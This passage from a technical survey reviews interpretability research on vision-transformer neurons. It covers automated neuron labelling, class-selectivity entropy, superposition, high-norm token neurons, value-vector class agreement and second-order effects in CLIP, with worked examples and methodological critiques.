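1. CLIP scores every image in a collection against every word in a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The model under study processes the same images, and the researchers record the neuron's average activation on each.
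3. The neuron's label is the word whose scores best match its activations, with most weight on the images that activate it strongly.

To check the labels, they used the output units of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each of these units stands for one class, so its correct label is known. The table shows how close the labels came to the class names, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

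| Images | Word list | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | the ImageNet class names | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | 0.37 |

The method works very well when the list contains the right word. For a hidden neuron, nobody knows whether the list contains it, and the method returns the best-matching word regardless. In a separate evaluation of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5%. Oikarinen and Weng also note that some labels are more abstract than the neuron's behaviour justifies.

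Later methods generate their own descriptions. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a concept and an image generator draw five pictures of it, then measures how strongly the pictures activate the unit. The language model revises the concept based on the scores, for ten rounds. In one case, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tries a different improvement by also giving the labelling model contrasting examples.

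Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how often a generated picture of a unit's labelled concept activates the unit more than a control image does. For ViT-B/16, this happened 94% of the time with their labels and 74% with CLIP-Dissect's. The benchmark favors their method, which also uses activations on generated pictures to choose labels. The units were outputs of the whole encoder, so the scores may not carry over to MLP neurons.

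They also compared activations on individual images with how well the label fitted each image, as scored by another vision-language model. For ViT-B/16, the correlation was only 0.026 with their labels and 0.007 with CLIP-Dissect's. Noise in the fit scores probably explains some of the weakness of these correlations. Even so, a label that passes a test on pictures of its own concept can still predict very little about the unit's activation on ordinary images.

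### From edges to objects

Ghiasi and colleagues found that in ViT-B/32, neurons in early blocks respond to edges and textures, those in middle blocks to parts of objects, and those in deep blocks to whole objects. Convolutional networks show the same progression. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also describes edges, curves and coarse textures in a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, but it studies sparse features learned from the activations rather than individual neurons. In blind ratings, people found the neurons harder to interpret.

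Some neurons respond to an object's surroundings. One in block 6 of ViT-B/16 fires on grass with snow, and it is active only on the background in a picture of a wolf. Such neurons may be one source of the class information in background patches.

Deep neurons in supervised classifiers and CLIP models seem to respond to different kinds of things. In classifiers, Ghiasi and colleagues mostly found neurons that respond to single objects or common backgrounds. In CLIP, they found one that responds to skulls, zombies and bloody weapons, and another that responds to disco balls, loudspeakers and record players. Each neuron's images share a theme, death or music, but look very different. This difference between the models is plausible because captions mention themes and ImageNet labels don't. However, the evidence is a set of selected examples, with no count of how common such neurons are in either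 kind of model.

### Measuring class selectivity

A neuron for wheels helps to recognise cars, bicycles and shopping carts, while a neuron for stripes of one particular kind may serve only zebras. Entropy puts a number on this difference. Let $m_c$ be the neuron's average activation on images of class $c$, with negative values set to zero. Its share for each class and its entropy are

$$p_c = \frac{m_c}{\sum_{c'} m_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

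where a class with a share of zero adds nothing. An entropy of 0 means that the neuron responds to one class only. With 1,000 classes the maximum is about 9.97, for a neuron that responds equally to all of them. The value $2^H$ is easier to read, as it gives the effective number of classes the neuron serves:

| Neuron's shares | $H$ | $2^H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% zebra | 0 | 1 |
| 25% each for four classes | 2 | 4 |
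| 70% zebra, 10% each for three others | 1.36 | 2.6 |

For the neuron that serves four classes equally, the calculation is $-4 \times 0.25 \times \log_2 0.25 = 2$.

Weak background activity can distort this measure badly. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 1 on zebras and 0.01 on each of the other 999 classes. The small values add up to 9.99, so zebras account for only 9% of the total. The entropy is about 9.5, almost the maximum, although the neuron fires a hundred times more strongly for zebras than for any other class. One remedy is to count classes only among the neuron's top images, but this again leaves out most of its behaviour.

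Entropy also ignores how classes are related. Four breeds of terrier and four unrelated objects give the same value of 2.

### CLIP and coloured shapes

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, applied entropy to simple visual features instead of classes. They made 500 images with one to five objects each, using 16 features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each unit, they took the 30 images that activated it most, counted how often each feature occurred in them, and computed the entropy of the counts.

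The model was CLIP ViT-L/14, and the units were the 1,024 outputs of the MLP layer in each of its 24 blocks. Each output is a weighted sum over all the neurons in its layer, not a single neuron, so one would expect it to mix features even if every neuron were perfectly selective.

The units with the lowest entropy showed clear preferences, often for several features at once. Unit 563 in block 16 responded to circles and squares, and to pink and red. Unit 466 in block 18 preferred pink and black shapes. High-entropy units showed no visible pattern, possibly because what they respond to doesn't occur in such simple pictures.

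The entropy scale is hard to interpret here because every object has a shape, a colour and a position. If a perfect detector of red had top images that each contained one red object of random shape and position, red would account for only a third of the counts, and the entropy would be 3.13 out of a possible 4. A detector that responds only to red squares would score 2.36. Selecting for low entropy therefore favours units that respond to combinations, so the selected units don't show how common mixed responses are across the model.

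Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also asked whether shared units explain why CLIP confuses, say, a red square with a red circle. They measured the sharing of two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ by adding up, over the 1,000 units with the lowest entropy,

$$\frac{a_{f_1} + a_{f_2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} a_{f_j}}$$

where $a_f$ is the share of feature $f$ in a unit's counts. Pairs with higher totals lay closer together in CLIP's output and led to more errors, though the researchers call the correlation weak. But the shares of each unit add up to 1, so the formula reduces to $a_{f_1} + a_{f_2}$. A unit devoted entirely to red counts as much towards the pair "red and square" as one split evenly between the two. The measure shows how prominent the features are among the units and can't show whether the same units carry both.

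### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to a single coherent thing. The proposed reason for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

Four neurons can represent six features by sharing, for example, if each feature activates a different pair of neurons. Each neuron then responds to three features, but the pair that fires still identifies the feature. The code becomes ambiguous when two features occur together. If all four neurons fire, any of three combinations of features could be the cause. Superposition therefore causes little ambiguity when features are rare and seldom coincide, which is true of most objects in photographs.

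Looking at one neuron at a time can therefore miss information that the layer holds. In the example, the four neurons together identify a feature that none of them identifies alone.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on how we describe what it responds to. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron that fires for both cats and dogs is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because an observer overlooks a texture or curve shared by pictures of very different objects.

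### Shared neurons and model size

Dravid and colleagues studied how selectivity changes as models grow. They separated neurons that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons, from the rest. To find them, they ran 50,000 generated images, evenly spread over the ImageNet classes, through pairs of models and correlated the patch activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as shared if each was the other's best match.

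The image models had from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They included OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The researchers compared each with an image generator of similar size. None was a supervised classifier such as ViT or DeiT.

The number of shared neurons grew with the total number $N$ roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion of neurons that are shared is about 60% lower. Chance matches don't explain the trend. When the researchers scrambled the correspondence between the images, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number no longer grew steadily with model size.

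At each model size, GPT-5.4 then judged five groups of 100 shared neurons and five groups of 100 others, counting a neuron as monosemantic if its top 20 images showed one coherent feature. In OpenCLIP, the proportion judged monosemantic rose with model size among the shared neurons and fell among the rest. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in a measure that needs no judge, the kurtosis of a neuron's values before the nonlinearity, which is high when the neuron is usually quiet and occasionally very active.

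Some gap between the groups is to be expected, because a neuron with one clear feature is easier to match across models than one with an arbitrary mixture. The widening of the gap is more informative. Dravid and colleagues explain it with a model of superposition in which features compete for clean representation. Feature number $r$ has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and its isolation $s_r$ is the strength of its signal in its best neuron relative to everything else there. The network maximises

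$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that each further gain in isolation is worth less than the one before. The best solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

with a cutoff $r_0$ that grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. A larger network thus isolates more features, and isolates the most important ones more cleanly. But the cutoff grows more slowly than the number of neurons, which leaves a growing majority of neurons to share the remaining features.

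The observed exponents correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Nobody measured $\beta$ independently, so the growth rate doesn't really test the theory. The widening gap is a better test. DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, doesn't follow the growth law at all, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that extra constraints in its training are the cause. The pattern therefore depends on a model's training as well as its size, and it may not hold for supervised classifiers.

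### Neurons that create high-norm tokens

Some neurons have functions that can't be described in terms of image content. In many image transformers, a few patch tokens become much longer vectors than the rest, usually in plain areas such as sky. These high-norm tokens receive much of the class token's attention. Darcet and colleagues, who described them in 2024, removed them by training models with extra empty tokens, called registers, that take over their role.

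In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long tokens to a small number of neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the long tokens appear after the MLP layer of block 7, where fewer than ten of the 3,072 neurons are consistently very active on them. Jiang and colleagues selected ten neurons from blocks 1 to 6 by their average activation on the patches that later become long. In DINOv2-L/14, the same analysis identified block 18 and fewer than 25 neurons.

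One experiment tested whether these neurons cause the long tokens by copying each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and setting its activation to zero everywhere else. The long token then appeared at the chosen patch, together with the class token's attention. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when they were given the selected neurons' high activation values. The effect must therefore depend on the selected neurons' value vectors as well as on how strongly the neurons fire. These vectors have unusually large numbers in the same few coordinates.

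Setting the selected neurons to zero everywhere reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. When the researchers instead moved the activations to an extra empty token, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The model needs a high-norm token somewhere, but that token doesn't have to be part of the image. A large drop in accuracy after ablating neurons therefore doesn't prove that they encode a class.

These neurons tend to fire on plain patches, so Jiang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the neurons' role as independent of the image. A labelling method would probably call them detectors of sky or blank walls, which would be misleading about their function even though it correctly describes when they fire.

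The long tokens hold plenty of class information. In DINOv2-L/14, a linear probe on one of them reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a patch in the centre and 85.6% for the class token. But they seem to lose the content of their own patch. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has another object's name written on it. Moving the long tokens onto the writing cut how often this fooled CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as covering the writing did.

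Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a different view of these tokens in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. In one layer of DINOv2-small, they found mostly texture and background in the tokens, and removing the five most active sparse features from them made the final patch tokens only 0.31% less similar to the originals. But they counted the longest 2.37% of tokens as long, much as *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2%. Such a rule always selects some tokens, even in a model where none is unusually long. Jiang and colleagues used a fixed minimum length and larger models, so the two groups may not have examined the same phenomenon.

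## What a neuron writes: class directions in the output weights

When an MLP neuron fires, it adds its value vector to the token, and the effect on each class score depends on the angle between that vector and the class direction. Consider a toy model with three numbers per token and three classes, whose directions are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. One neuron has the value vector $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and the dot product $x \cdot k$ of the current token and the neuron's key is 2.

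1. GELU turns the match of 2 into an activation of about 1.95.
2. The neuron adds $1.95 \times (0.8, 0.6, 0) \approx (1.56, 1.17, 0)$ to the token.
3. If the token goes straight to the class head, the first class gains 1.56, the second gains 1.17 and the third gains nothing.

The odds of the first class grow by a factor of $e^{1.56}$, or about 4.8, against the third class, but only by $e^{0.39}$, or about 1.5, against the second. The neuron therefore mainly separates the first two classes from the third, and only slightly favors the first over the second. If the match were −1 instead, GELU would output −0.16, and the neuron would lower the first two scores by 0.13 and 0.10.

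ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so some class directions must overlap. A value vector that raises one class's score therefore usually changes the scores of other classes too.

### Matching value vectors to classes

Vilas and colleagues projected the value vectors of their seven classifiers onto the class directions. They first scaled all the vectors to length 1, which makes each product a cosine: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For every class $c$ and layer $\ell$ they then kept only the best match:

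$$A_c^{\ell} = \max_i \cos(w_c, v_i^{\ell})$$

They call this the class-value agreement score. If the toy neuron were the only one in its layer, the scores of the three classes would be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

The researchers computed the same score for attention layers, which also end in an output matrix whose rows can serve as value vectors. In deep blocks, both attention and MLP layers scored significantly higher than the same layers in a model with random weights. Peak scores were higher in the MLP layers. Of the seven models, only the one with average pooling didn't show this pattern.

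A high score means that at least one value vector in the layer resembles the class direction. It is weak evidence about the typical neuron, because 1,000 well-aligned neurons, one per class, would give an MLP layer perfect scores even if the other 2,072 were unrelated to classes. The maximum also leaves out neurons whose value vectors point away from a class direction, such as one with a cosine of −0.4 with "zebra". Scaling to length 1 removes the size of the effect, so a short value vector can score well while adding very little to the token.

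### What chance alone produces

Even random vectors produce some good matches if there are enough of them. The cosine of two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, a value that Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, also gives. For 768 dimensions that is 0.036. But the best of 3,072 random draws lies about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and $3.5 \times 0.036$ is about 0.13. The same calculation gives the other values in this table:

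| Comparison in 768 dimensions | Cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|
| One value vector and one class direction (typical size) | 0.036 |
| Best of 768 value vectors for one class (attention layer) | 0.11 |
| Best of 3,072 value vectors for one class (MLP layer) | 0.13 |
| Best of all pairs of 3,072 value vectors and 1,000 classes | 0.18 |

These are rough estimates based on the normal distribution, not measurements from any of the studies. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derive the exact limiting behaviour of such extreme angles in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. A cosine of 0.13 between a value vector and "zebra" is therefore no evidence of a zebra neuron if someone found it by searching the whole layer. In ViT-L/16, which has wider tokens, the best of the 4,096 neurons in each layer would reach about 0.11 by chance.

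Vilas and colleagues compare the trained model with a random-weight model that has the same number of value vectors, so their comparison already accounts for the search over vectors. It accounts less well for the search when comparing MLP and attention layers, because an MLP layer has four times as many value vectors to choose from. But the larger choice adds only about 0.01 to 0.02 to the MLP peak, so it matters only if the two peaks are close.

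A more serious problem is that learned vectors often share a common direction, which random ones don't. Luisto measured the cosines between the input word vectors of 13 language models and found a positive average in every one, from 0.02 to 0.53. For GPT-2 the average was 0.27, more than seven times the typical size for random vectors of the same width. Nobody has shown that class directions behave in the same way, but it is easy to see what would follow. Write each class direction as a shared part $m$ plus a part $d_c$ of its own:

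$$v \cdot w_c = v \cdot m + v \cdot d_c$$

The term $v \cdot m$, where $m$ is the average class direction, is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. A value vector that points along $m$ could therefore have a high cosine with all 1,000 classes and favour none of them. Subtracting $m$ before computing the cosines would remove the problem. A stricter baseline would keep the trained class head and replace only the value vectors with random ones that have the same mean and spread.

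### Value vectors that favour related classes

The best evidence that value vectors encode something meaningful comes from the classes that a single vector favours. Vilas and colleagues inspected MLP layers with high agreement scores and list examples from block 11, the second-to-last:

| Model | Classes that one value vector favours most |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball, croquet ball |
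| ViT-B/32 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |
| ViT-B/32 | Groenendael, Scotch terrier, Afghan hound, flat-coated retriever, Newfoundland dog |
| ViT-B/32 | strawberry, pineapple, tray, banana |
| ViT-B/16 | microphone, radio, electric guitar, loudspeaker |
| ViT-B/16 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola |
| ViT-B/16 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

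The classes in some of these groups are the same kind of object, but others seem to share an appearance or setting. Four of the five dog breeds usually have black coats, so their neuron may write something like "black dog", which isn't an ImageNet class. A boathouse, a paddle, a water buffalo and a gondola have little in common except water. The tray is probably grouped with the fruit because fruit often lies on trays. The catamaran among the rodents and hares has no obvious explanation.

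All 14 vectors that the researchers list have index numbers of 40 or lower, out of 3,072. The researchers may have read through the layer from the start and found coherent groups quickly, which would suggest that such groups are common. However, they don't report how many vectors they looked at or how many made no sense.

Even a random vector would probably produce some coherent groups of classes. If the directions for "collie" and "border collie" are similar, any vector near one is also near the other, and both classes appear at the top of its list. The grouping then comes from the class head, not the neuron. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues tested random vectors in GPT-2 and found that they accounted for a fair part of the apparent concepts, but the image examples lack such a control.

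### Agreement between keys and values on real images

A value vector affects the layer's output only when its neuron fires. To check whether neurons for a class fire on images of that class, Vilas and colleagues found the five neurons with the highest activations in a layer for each token, then identified the five classes that each neuron's value vector most strongly promoted. The key-value agreement rate is the share of tokens for which the correct class is among those classes.

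If one hit among the five neurons is enough, guessing would succeed in

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{5}{1000}\right)^5 \approx 2.5\%$$

of cases with 1,000 classes. For the CIFAR-100 model, with only 100 classes, the figure is about 23%, so its rates aren't comparable with the others.

The rate in the MLP layers peaked in the second-to-last blocks. The rate in the attention layers was higher in the early blocks, peaked in the last blocks, and generally reached a higher maximum. The average-pooling model had low rates throughout.

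Geva and colleagues started from a neuron and the text that activated it most, so their match rate of 3.5% is a fraction of neurons. The procedure here runs in the opposite direction, and the image rates are fractions of tokens. A few neurons that are active on many tokens could produce a high rate for tokens even if most neurons in the layer never matched anything.

Starting from the neuron also lets researchers check which value vectors are reliable. Geva and colleagues selected the 100 value vectors that gave their top word the highest probability. Of these, 97 came from layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted word came next in at least one of the 50 texts that most activated the neuron. The same test would be easy to run on images, using each top image's label in place of the next word.

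For every model except the one with average pooling, agreement in the second-to-last MLP layers was significantly higher on correctly classified images than on misclassified ones. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the key-value mechanism has a meaningful effect on performance. But their measure is agreement with the correct class, and a model that misclassifies an image gives a different class the highest score. If a model mistakes an impala for an ibex, its active neurons would probably favour "ibex", whether or not they caused the mistake. Difficult images, with small or hidden objects, could also lower both agreement and accuracy.

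A simple check would be to measure agreement with the predicted class on misclassified images. If it were as high as on correctly classified images, the lower agreement with the true class would only reflect the misclassification. Testing whether the neurons cause the prediction requires changing them. *ReMem* (2025) describes such a test on a base-size ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The researchers set single neurons to zero to identify the images whose output depended on them. The most critical neurons in block 11 were highly predictive of the class, though the evidence consists of selected examples.

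### What the keys of late neurons respond to

Vilas and colleagues did not determine what the keys detect, which makes the agreement between keys and values harder to interpret. In *FFNet*, Yun, Lee and Ro (2024) studied what keys detect in the last layer of PoolFormer-M36, an image model that mixes patches by local averaging instead of attention. For each ImageNet class, they found the neurons with the highest average activation.

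Some of these neurons were specific to one class and fired on the same part of the object across images. Others responded to a group of classes, such as one that was mostly inactive except on classes with wheels. Two neurons were among the five most active for most of the classes. One fired on the object's surroundings and was in the top five 71.7% of the time. The other fired on objects of nearly any kind and was in the top five 84.6% of the time. ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, has two neurons that behave similarly.

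Neurons that fire for almost everything can lower the agreement rate, which is based on only the five most active neurons on each token. If such neurons usually take two of the five places, only three remain for neurons that could distinguish the classes, and the rate may be low even though a neuron in sixth or tenth place writes the correct class. Comparing each activation with the neuron's own average over many images would reduce this problem.

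Yun and colleagues found that class-specific neurons in ViT-B fired on the object, its immediate surroundings and plain background. By the late blocks, attention has spread information across the image, so a neuron can add the "zebra" class direction to the representation of a grass patch.

### How far one neuron dominates a layer

A layer's output is the sum of thousands of value vectors, so the class it favours most may differ from the one any single neuron favours. Vilas and colleagues compared the top class of each layer's output with the top classes of the layer's five most active neurons. In the second-to-last MLP layers, the output's top class matched that of at least one of the five neurons in 50% to 70% of cases, again except in the average-pooling model. Five classes chosen at random from 1,000 would include the output's top class 0.5% of the time. In attention layers, more than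 70% of outputs matched none of the five, except in the CIFAR-100 model.

Matches were much rarer in Geva and colleagues' language model, at most about 32%, even though they counted a match with any of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A match is less likely with a vocabulary of roughly 270,000 words than with a list of 1,000 classes, so the figures don't show that image neurons are more independent. Most of the language matches involved simple cases. In 60% of them the word to predict was a common one such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the input had fewer than five tokens. The researchers suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns, while rarer ones need a combination of neurons. Nobody seems to have checked whether the image matches also come mainly from easy pictures.

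A neuron's top class can match the layer's even if the neuron didn't determine the output. Suppose that each of the five most active neurons adds 0.3 to the logit of "zebra", while 200 weaker neurons each add 0.05. "Zebra" is the top class for the layer and for all five neurons. But the five supply only 1.5 of the total 11.5, and "zebra" would still be the layer's top class without them. The 50% to 70% figure is therefore an upper limit on how often one of the five could account for the layer's top class by itself.

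To measure dominance, one would compute the share of the class score that each neuron supplies:

$$\frac{a_i\,(v_i \cdot w_c)}{\sum_j a_j\,(v_j \cdot w_c)}$$

This also accounts for the length of the value vector, which a ranking by activation leaves out. The share is easiest to interpret when few terms are negative, because neurons that cancel each other can make it larger than 1. Ablation evidence suggests that whole decisions depend on many units. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) needed an average of 15% of DeiT-III's units to reproduce its decisions about a single class.

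### The division of labour between attention and MLP layers

From these measurements, Vilas and colleagues conclude that MLP layers make strong class updates late in the network, while attention layers make weaker ones that start earlier and reach more tokens. The difference in reach is plausible from the way the two layers work. An MLP neuron's activation depends only on the token it acts on. For attention, the corresponding coefficient of token $i$ adds up matches from every token $j$:

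$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j \cdot k)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. One striped patch can thus cause an attention layer to write to many other patches at once. An MLP layer can only work with what attention has already brought to a token.

The class similarity change rate, as the researchers call it, provides further support. They multiplied a layer's input and its output by the class head, and counted the tokens for which the correct class scored higher in the output. For attention layers, the rate was above chance in at least some blocks of every model, and was usually higher for the class token than for the patches. In early and middle blocks, these layers were more likely to raise the score on patches that showed the object than on background patches. For MLP layers, the rate peaked around the second-to-last block and was below chance elsewhere.

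It would be wrong to infer that early MLP layers work against the correct class. The "output" here is only the vector that the layer adds, without the token it is added to. The measure can therefore disagree with the layer's actual effect on the score:

| Score of the input | Score of the added vector | Score after adding | Counts as an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 8 | no |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | yes |

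A layer always fails this test if it adds a little evidence for the right class to a token that already has a high score for that class. A test of whether the layer raises the score would check that the added vector's own score for the class is above zero, and preferably above the vector's average score across all classes.

A second test checked whether a token's top class after each block matched the top class of the attention output, the MLP output or the token before the block. If it matched none of them, it counted as a compromise. Compromises were most common in early blocks. In later blocks, the token's top class more often matched that of the attention or MLP output. Attention had the most influence in the last block, and the MLP layers had the most in block 11, or somewhat nearer the end in the 24-block model. In the language model studied by Geva and colleagues, by contrast, a token's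 top word rarely came from the MLP layer. When the prediction changed, it usually changed to a word that ranked first neither in the layer's output nor in the token before the layer.

The comparison of individual value vectors is less secure for attention than for MLP layers. Like queries and keys, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ of an attention head occur only as a product, so for any invertible matrix $R$

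$$(W_V R)(R^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O$$

The model computes the same thing either way, but the rows of $R^{-1}W_O$ differ from the rows of $W_O$. An attention head therefore has no unique set of value vectors, and a different choice of $R$ could raise or lower its class-value agreement, its key-value agreement and its match with single units. Attention may look weak partly because it is measured in an arbitrary set of coordinates. An MLP layer doesn't have this freedom because of its GELU. The change rate and the test of the token's top class use whole layer outputs, so the choice of $R$ doesn't affect them.

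In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) replaced the output of the last layer with its average over the dataset, then did the same to the last two layers, and so on towards the input. DeiT and other models trained on ImageNet lost accuracy gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers had been replaced, while CLIP and DINOv2 dropped to zero after the last few.

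In a plain ViT, this amounts to reading the class token at an earlier layer and adding a constant. DeiT's class token must therefore carry usable class evidence well before the final blocks, so the strong late updates seem to reinforce class evidence that is already partly there. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to several layers encoding the same features. Their curves don't separate the contributions of MLP layers and attention, and DeiT wasn't one of the seven models in the earlier study.

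### Why average pooling is an exception

The last block in which an MLP layer can usefully write to the patches is block 11 with a class-token readout and block 12 with average pooling. In the average-pooling model, the MLP layers did influence the tokens' top class most in block 12, so their influence appears to peak in the last block where writing to the patches is useful.

Timing can explain why the peak moved, but not why so few of the average-pooling model's value vectors resemble a class. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the model spreads each class over many value vectors. Suppose that $n$ orthogonal value vectors of equal length add up to the direction for "zebra". Each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with that direction, which is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.2 for 25, and 0.13 for 60. The best match among random vectors is also 0.13, so the layer could write "zebra" perfectly without the class-value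 agreement score showing anything unusual.

Average pooling makes this kind of sharing easy, because the head's score for the average patch equals the average of its scores for the patches:

$$w_c \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} z_p = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot z_p$$

Here $z_p$ is the final token of patch $p$ and $P$ is the number of patches, omitting any normalisation. One neuron can write part of the class direction at patches on the zebra's head and another can write a different part at patches on its legs, and the average combines them. But a class-token model could combine parts from different patches in much the same way, since attention also forms weighted averages. The study includes only one average-pooling model, so the difference could also come from some other feature of its training.

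In class-token models, the peak in block 11 comes before the last attention layer, so the class that a value vector favours on a patch there may not be the class it supports in the prediction. What these neurons write to patches could therefore be misread in the same way as the inverted maps of Schaffer and colleagues.

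## How a neuron's output reaches the prediction

In a model that predicts from the class token, a neuron's output at an image patch affects the prediction only if a later attention layer carries it to that token. The output may change along the way, so researchers have to follow it through the rest of the network to find out which class the neuron supports.

When neuron $i$ fires on token $p$ with activation $a_{i,p}$, it adds the vector $a_{i,p}v_i$ to that token. If $p$ is the class token, the vector can stay in the residual stream until the final readout, which is the direct route. A later attention layer can also copy a transformed version of the vector from any token to the class token. Later MLP layers also receive the changed tokens, which changes their neurons' activations and therefore what those neurons add.

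Gandelsman and colleagues separate these routes in their 2024 study of CLIP. They call the direct route the first-order effect. The second-order effect reaches the output through later attention layers without passing through another MLP layer. They measure the indirect effect by replacing the neuron's activation and letting the rest of the network respond, so despite its name, it covers all routes, including the direct one.

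### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on images and captions from the web. Both encoders output vectors in the same space. Training pulls the vector $y$ of an image towards the vector $t$ of its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch, as measured by the cosine

$$\mathrm{sim}(y,t) = \frac{y \cdot t}{\|y\|\,\|t\|}$$

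To classify an image, a user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The user can change the list of classes without retraining the model.

The length of the image vector $y$ is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class the model predicts. If the text vectors $t_c$ have length 1, the model predicts the class with the highest $y \cdot t_c$, and the encoded class name serves as a class direction. To compute $y$, the model normalises the final class token and multiplies it by a projection matrix $P$. Since the class token is a sum of layer outputs, researchers can multiply any one of these outputs by $P$ and compare the result with any text, not only class names.

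### Direct effects in CLIP are nearly constant

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured how much the direct route matters. They replaced what every MLP layer adds directly to the output with its average over the ImageNet validation images, and left everything else as it was. The models were open versions of CLIP:

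| Model | Accuracy of the unchanged model | Percentage points lost with average direct MLP effects |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 3.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 1.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 1.7 |

The MLP layers' direct contribution is thus nearly the same for every image, so it does little to help tell images apart. In the same test on attention, averaging the direct effects of the last four layers reduced accuracy drastically, while averaging those of all the other layers hardly changed it.

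The test replaces the sum over all MLP neurons, so it reveals little about any one of them. The direct effects of two neurons could vary strongly between images but cancel each other out. The result also comes from CLIP. In the supervised classifiers that Vilas and colleagues studied, late MLP layers often determined which class a token favoured most, so their direct effects may not be negligible.

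### Deriving the second-order effect

If the MLP layers contribute so little directly, most of their influence must travel through other layers. The second-order effect follows a neuron's output through the attention layers in four steps:

1. Neuron $i$ in block $\ell$ adds $a_{i,p}v_i$ to each token $p$.
2. The residual stream carries this vector to every later attention layer. Attention head $h$ in block $m$ multiplies it by the head's value and output matrices. Their product, $W^{m,h}$, is fixed after training.
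3. The class token collects the result from all tokens. It weights each token $p$ by the attention $A_p^{m,h}$ that it pays to that token in this head.
4. The projection matrix $P$ takes the sum into the space that images and texts share.

Adding up all heads in all later blocks gives the second-order effect of the neuron on image $I$:

$$\phi_i(I) = \sum_{m>\ell}\;\sum_h \Big(\sum_p A_p^{m,h}\,a_{i,p}\Big)\;v_i\,W^{m,h}P$$

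The term in brackets is a single number that depends on the image. It scales the vector $v_iW^{m,h}P$, which is the same for every image, so the image determines only how much of that vector reaches the output. A neuron in block 10 of a 12-block model with 12 heads per block has 24 such vectors, one for each head in the two later attention layers.

Layer normalisation changes the lengths of the 24 vectors from image to image, but not their directions. It also adds constants, which Gandelsman and colleagues divide equally among the neurons.

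Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are two patches and one later attention head, and that the neuron is silent on the class token:

| Token | Neuron's activation | Attention from the class token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Patch 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The attention-weighted activation is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. Let the text direction of "zebra" be $(1, 0)$ and that of "horse" $(0, 1)$, and let the neuron's value vector be $(1, 0)$. Read directly, this is a perfect zebra neuron. But suppose that the head's matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(-0.2, 0.9)$, and that $P$ changes nothing. The second-order effect is then

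$$0.8 \times (-0.2,\; 0.9) = (-0.16,\; 0.72)$$

so the neuron slightly lowers the score of "zebra" and clearly raises that of "horse". If the class token paid 0.8 of its attention to patch 1 and 0.2 to patch 2, the weighted activation would be 1.7 and the effect more than twice as large, although the neuron fires exactly as before.

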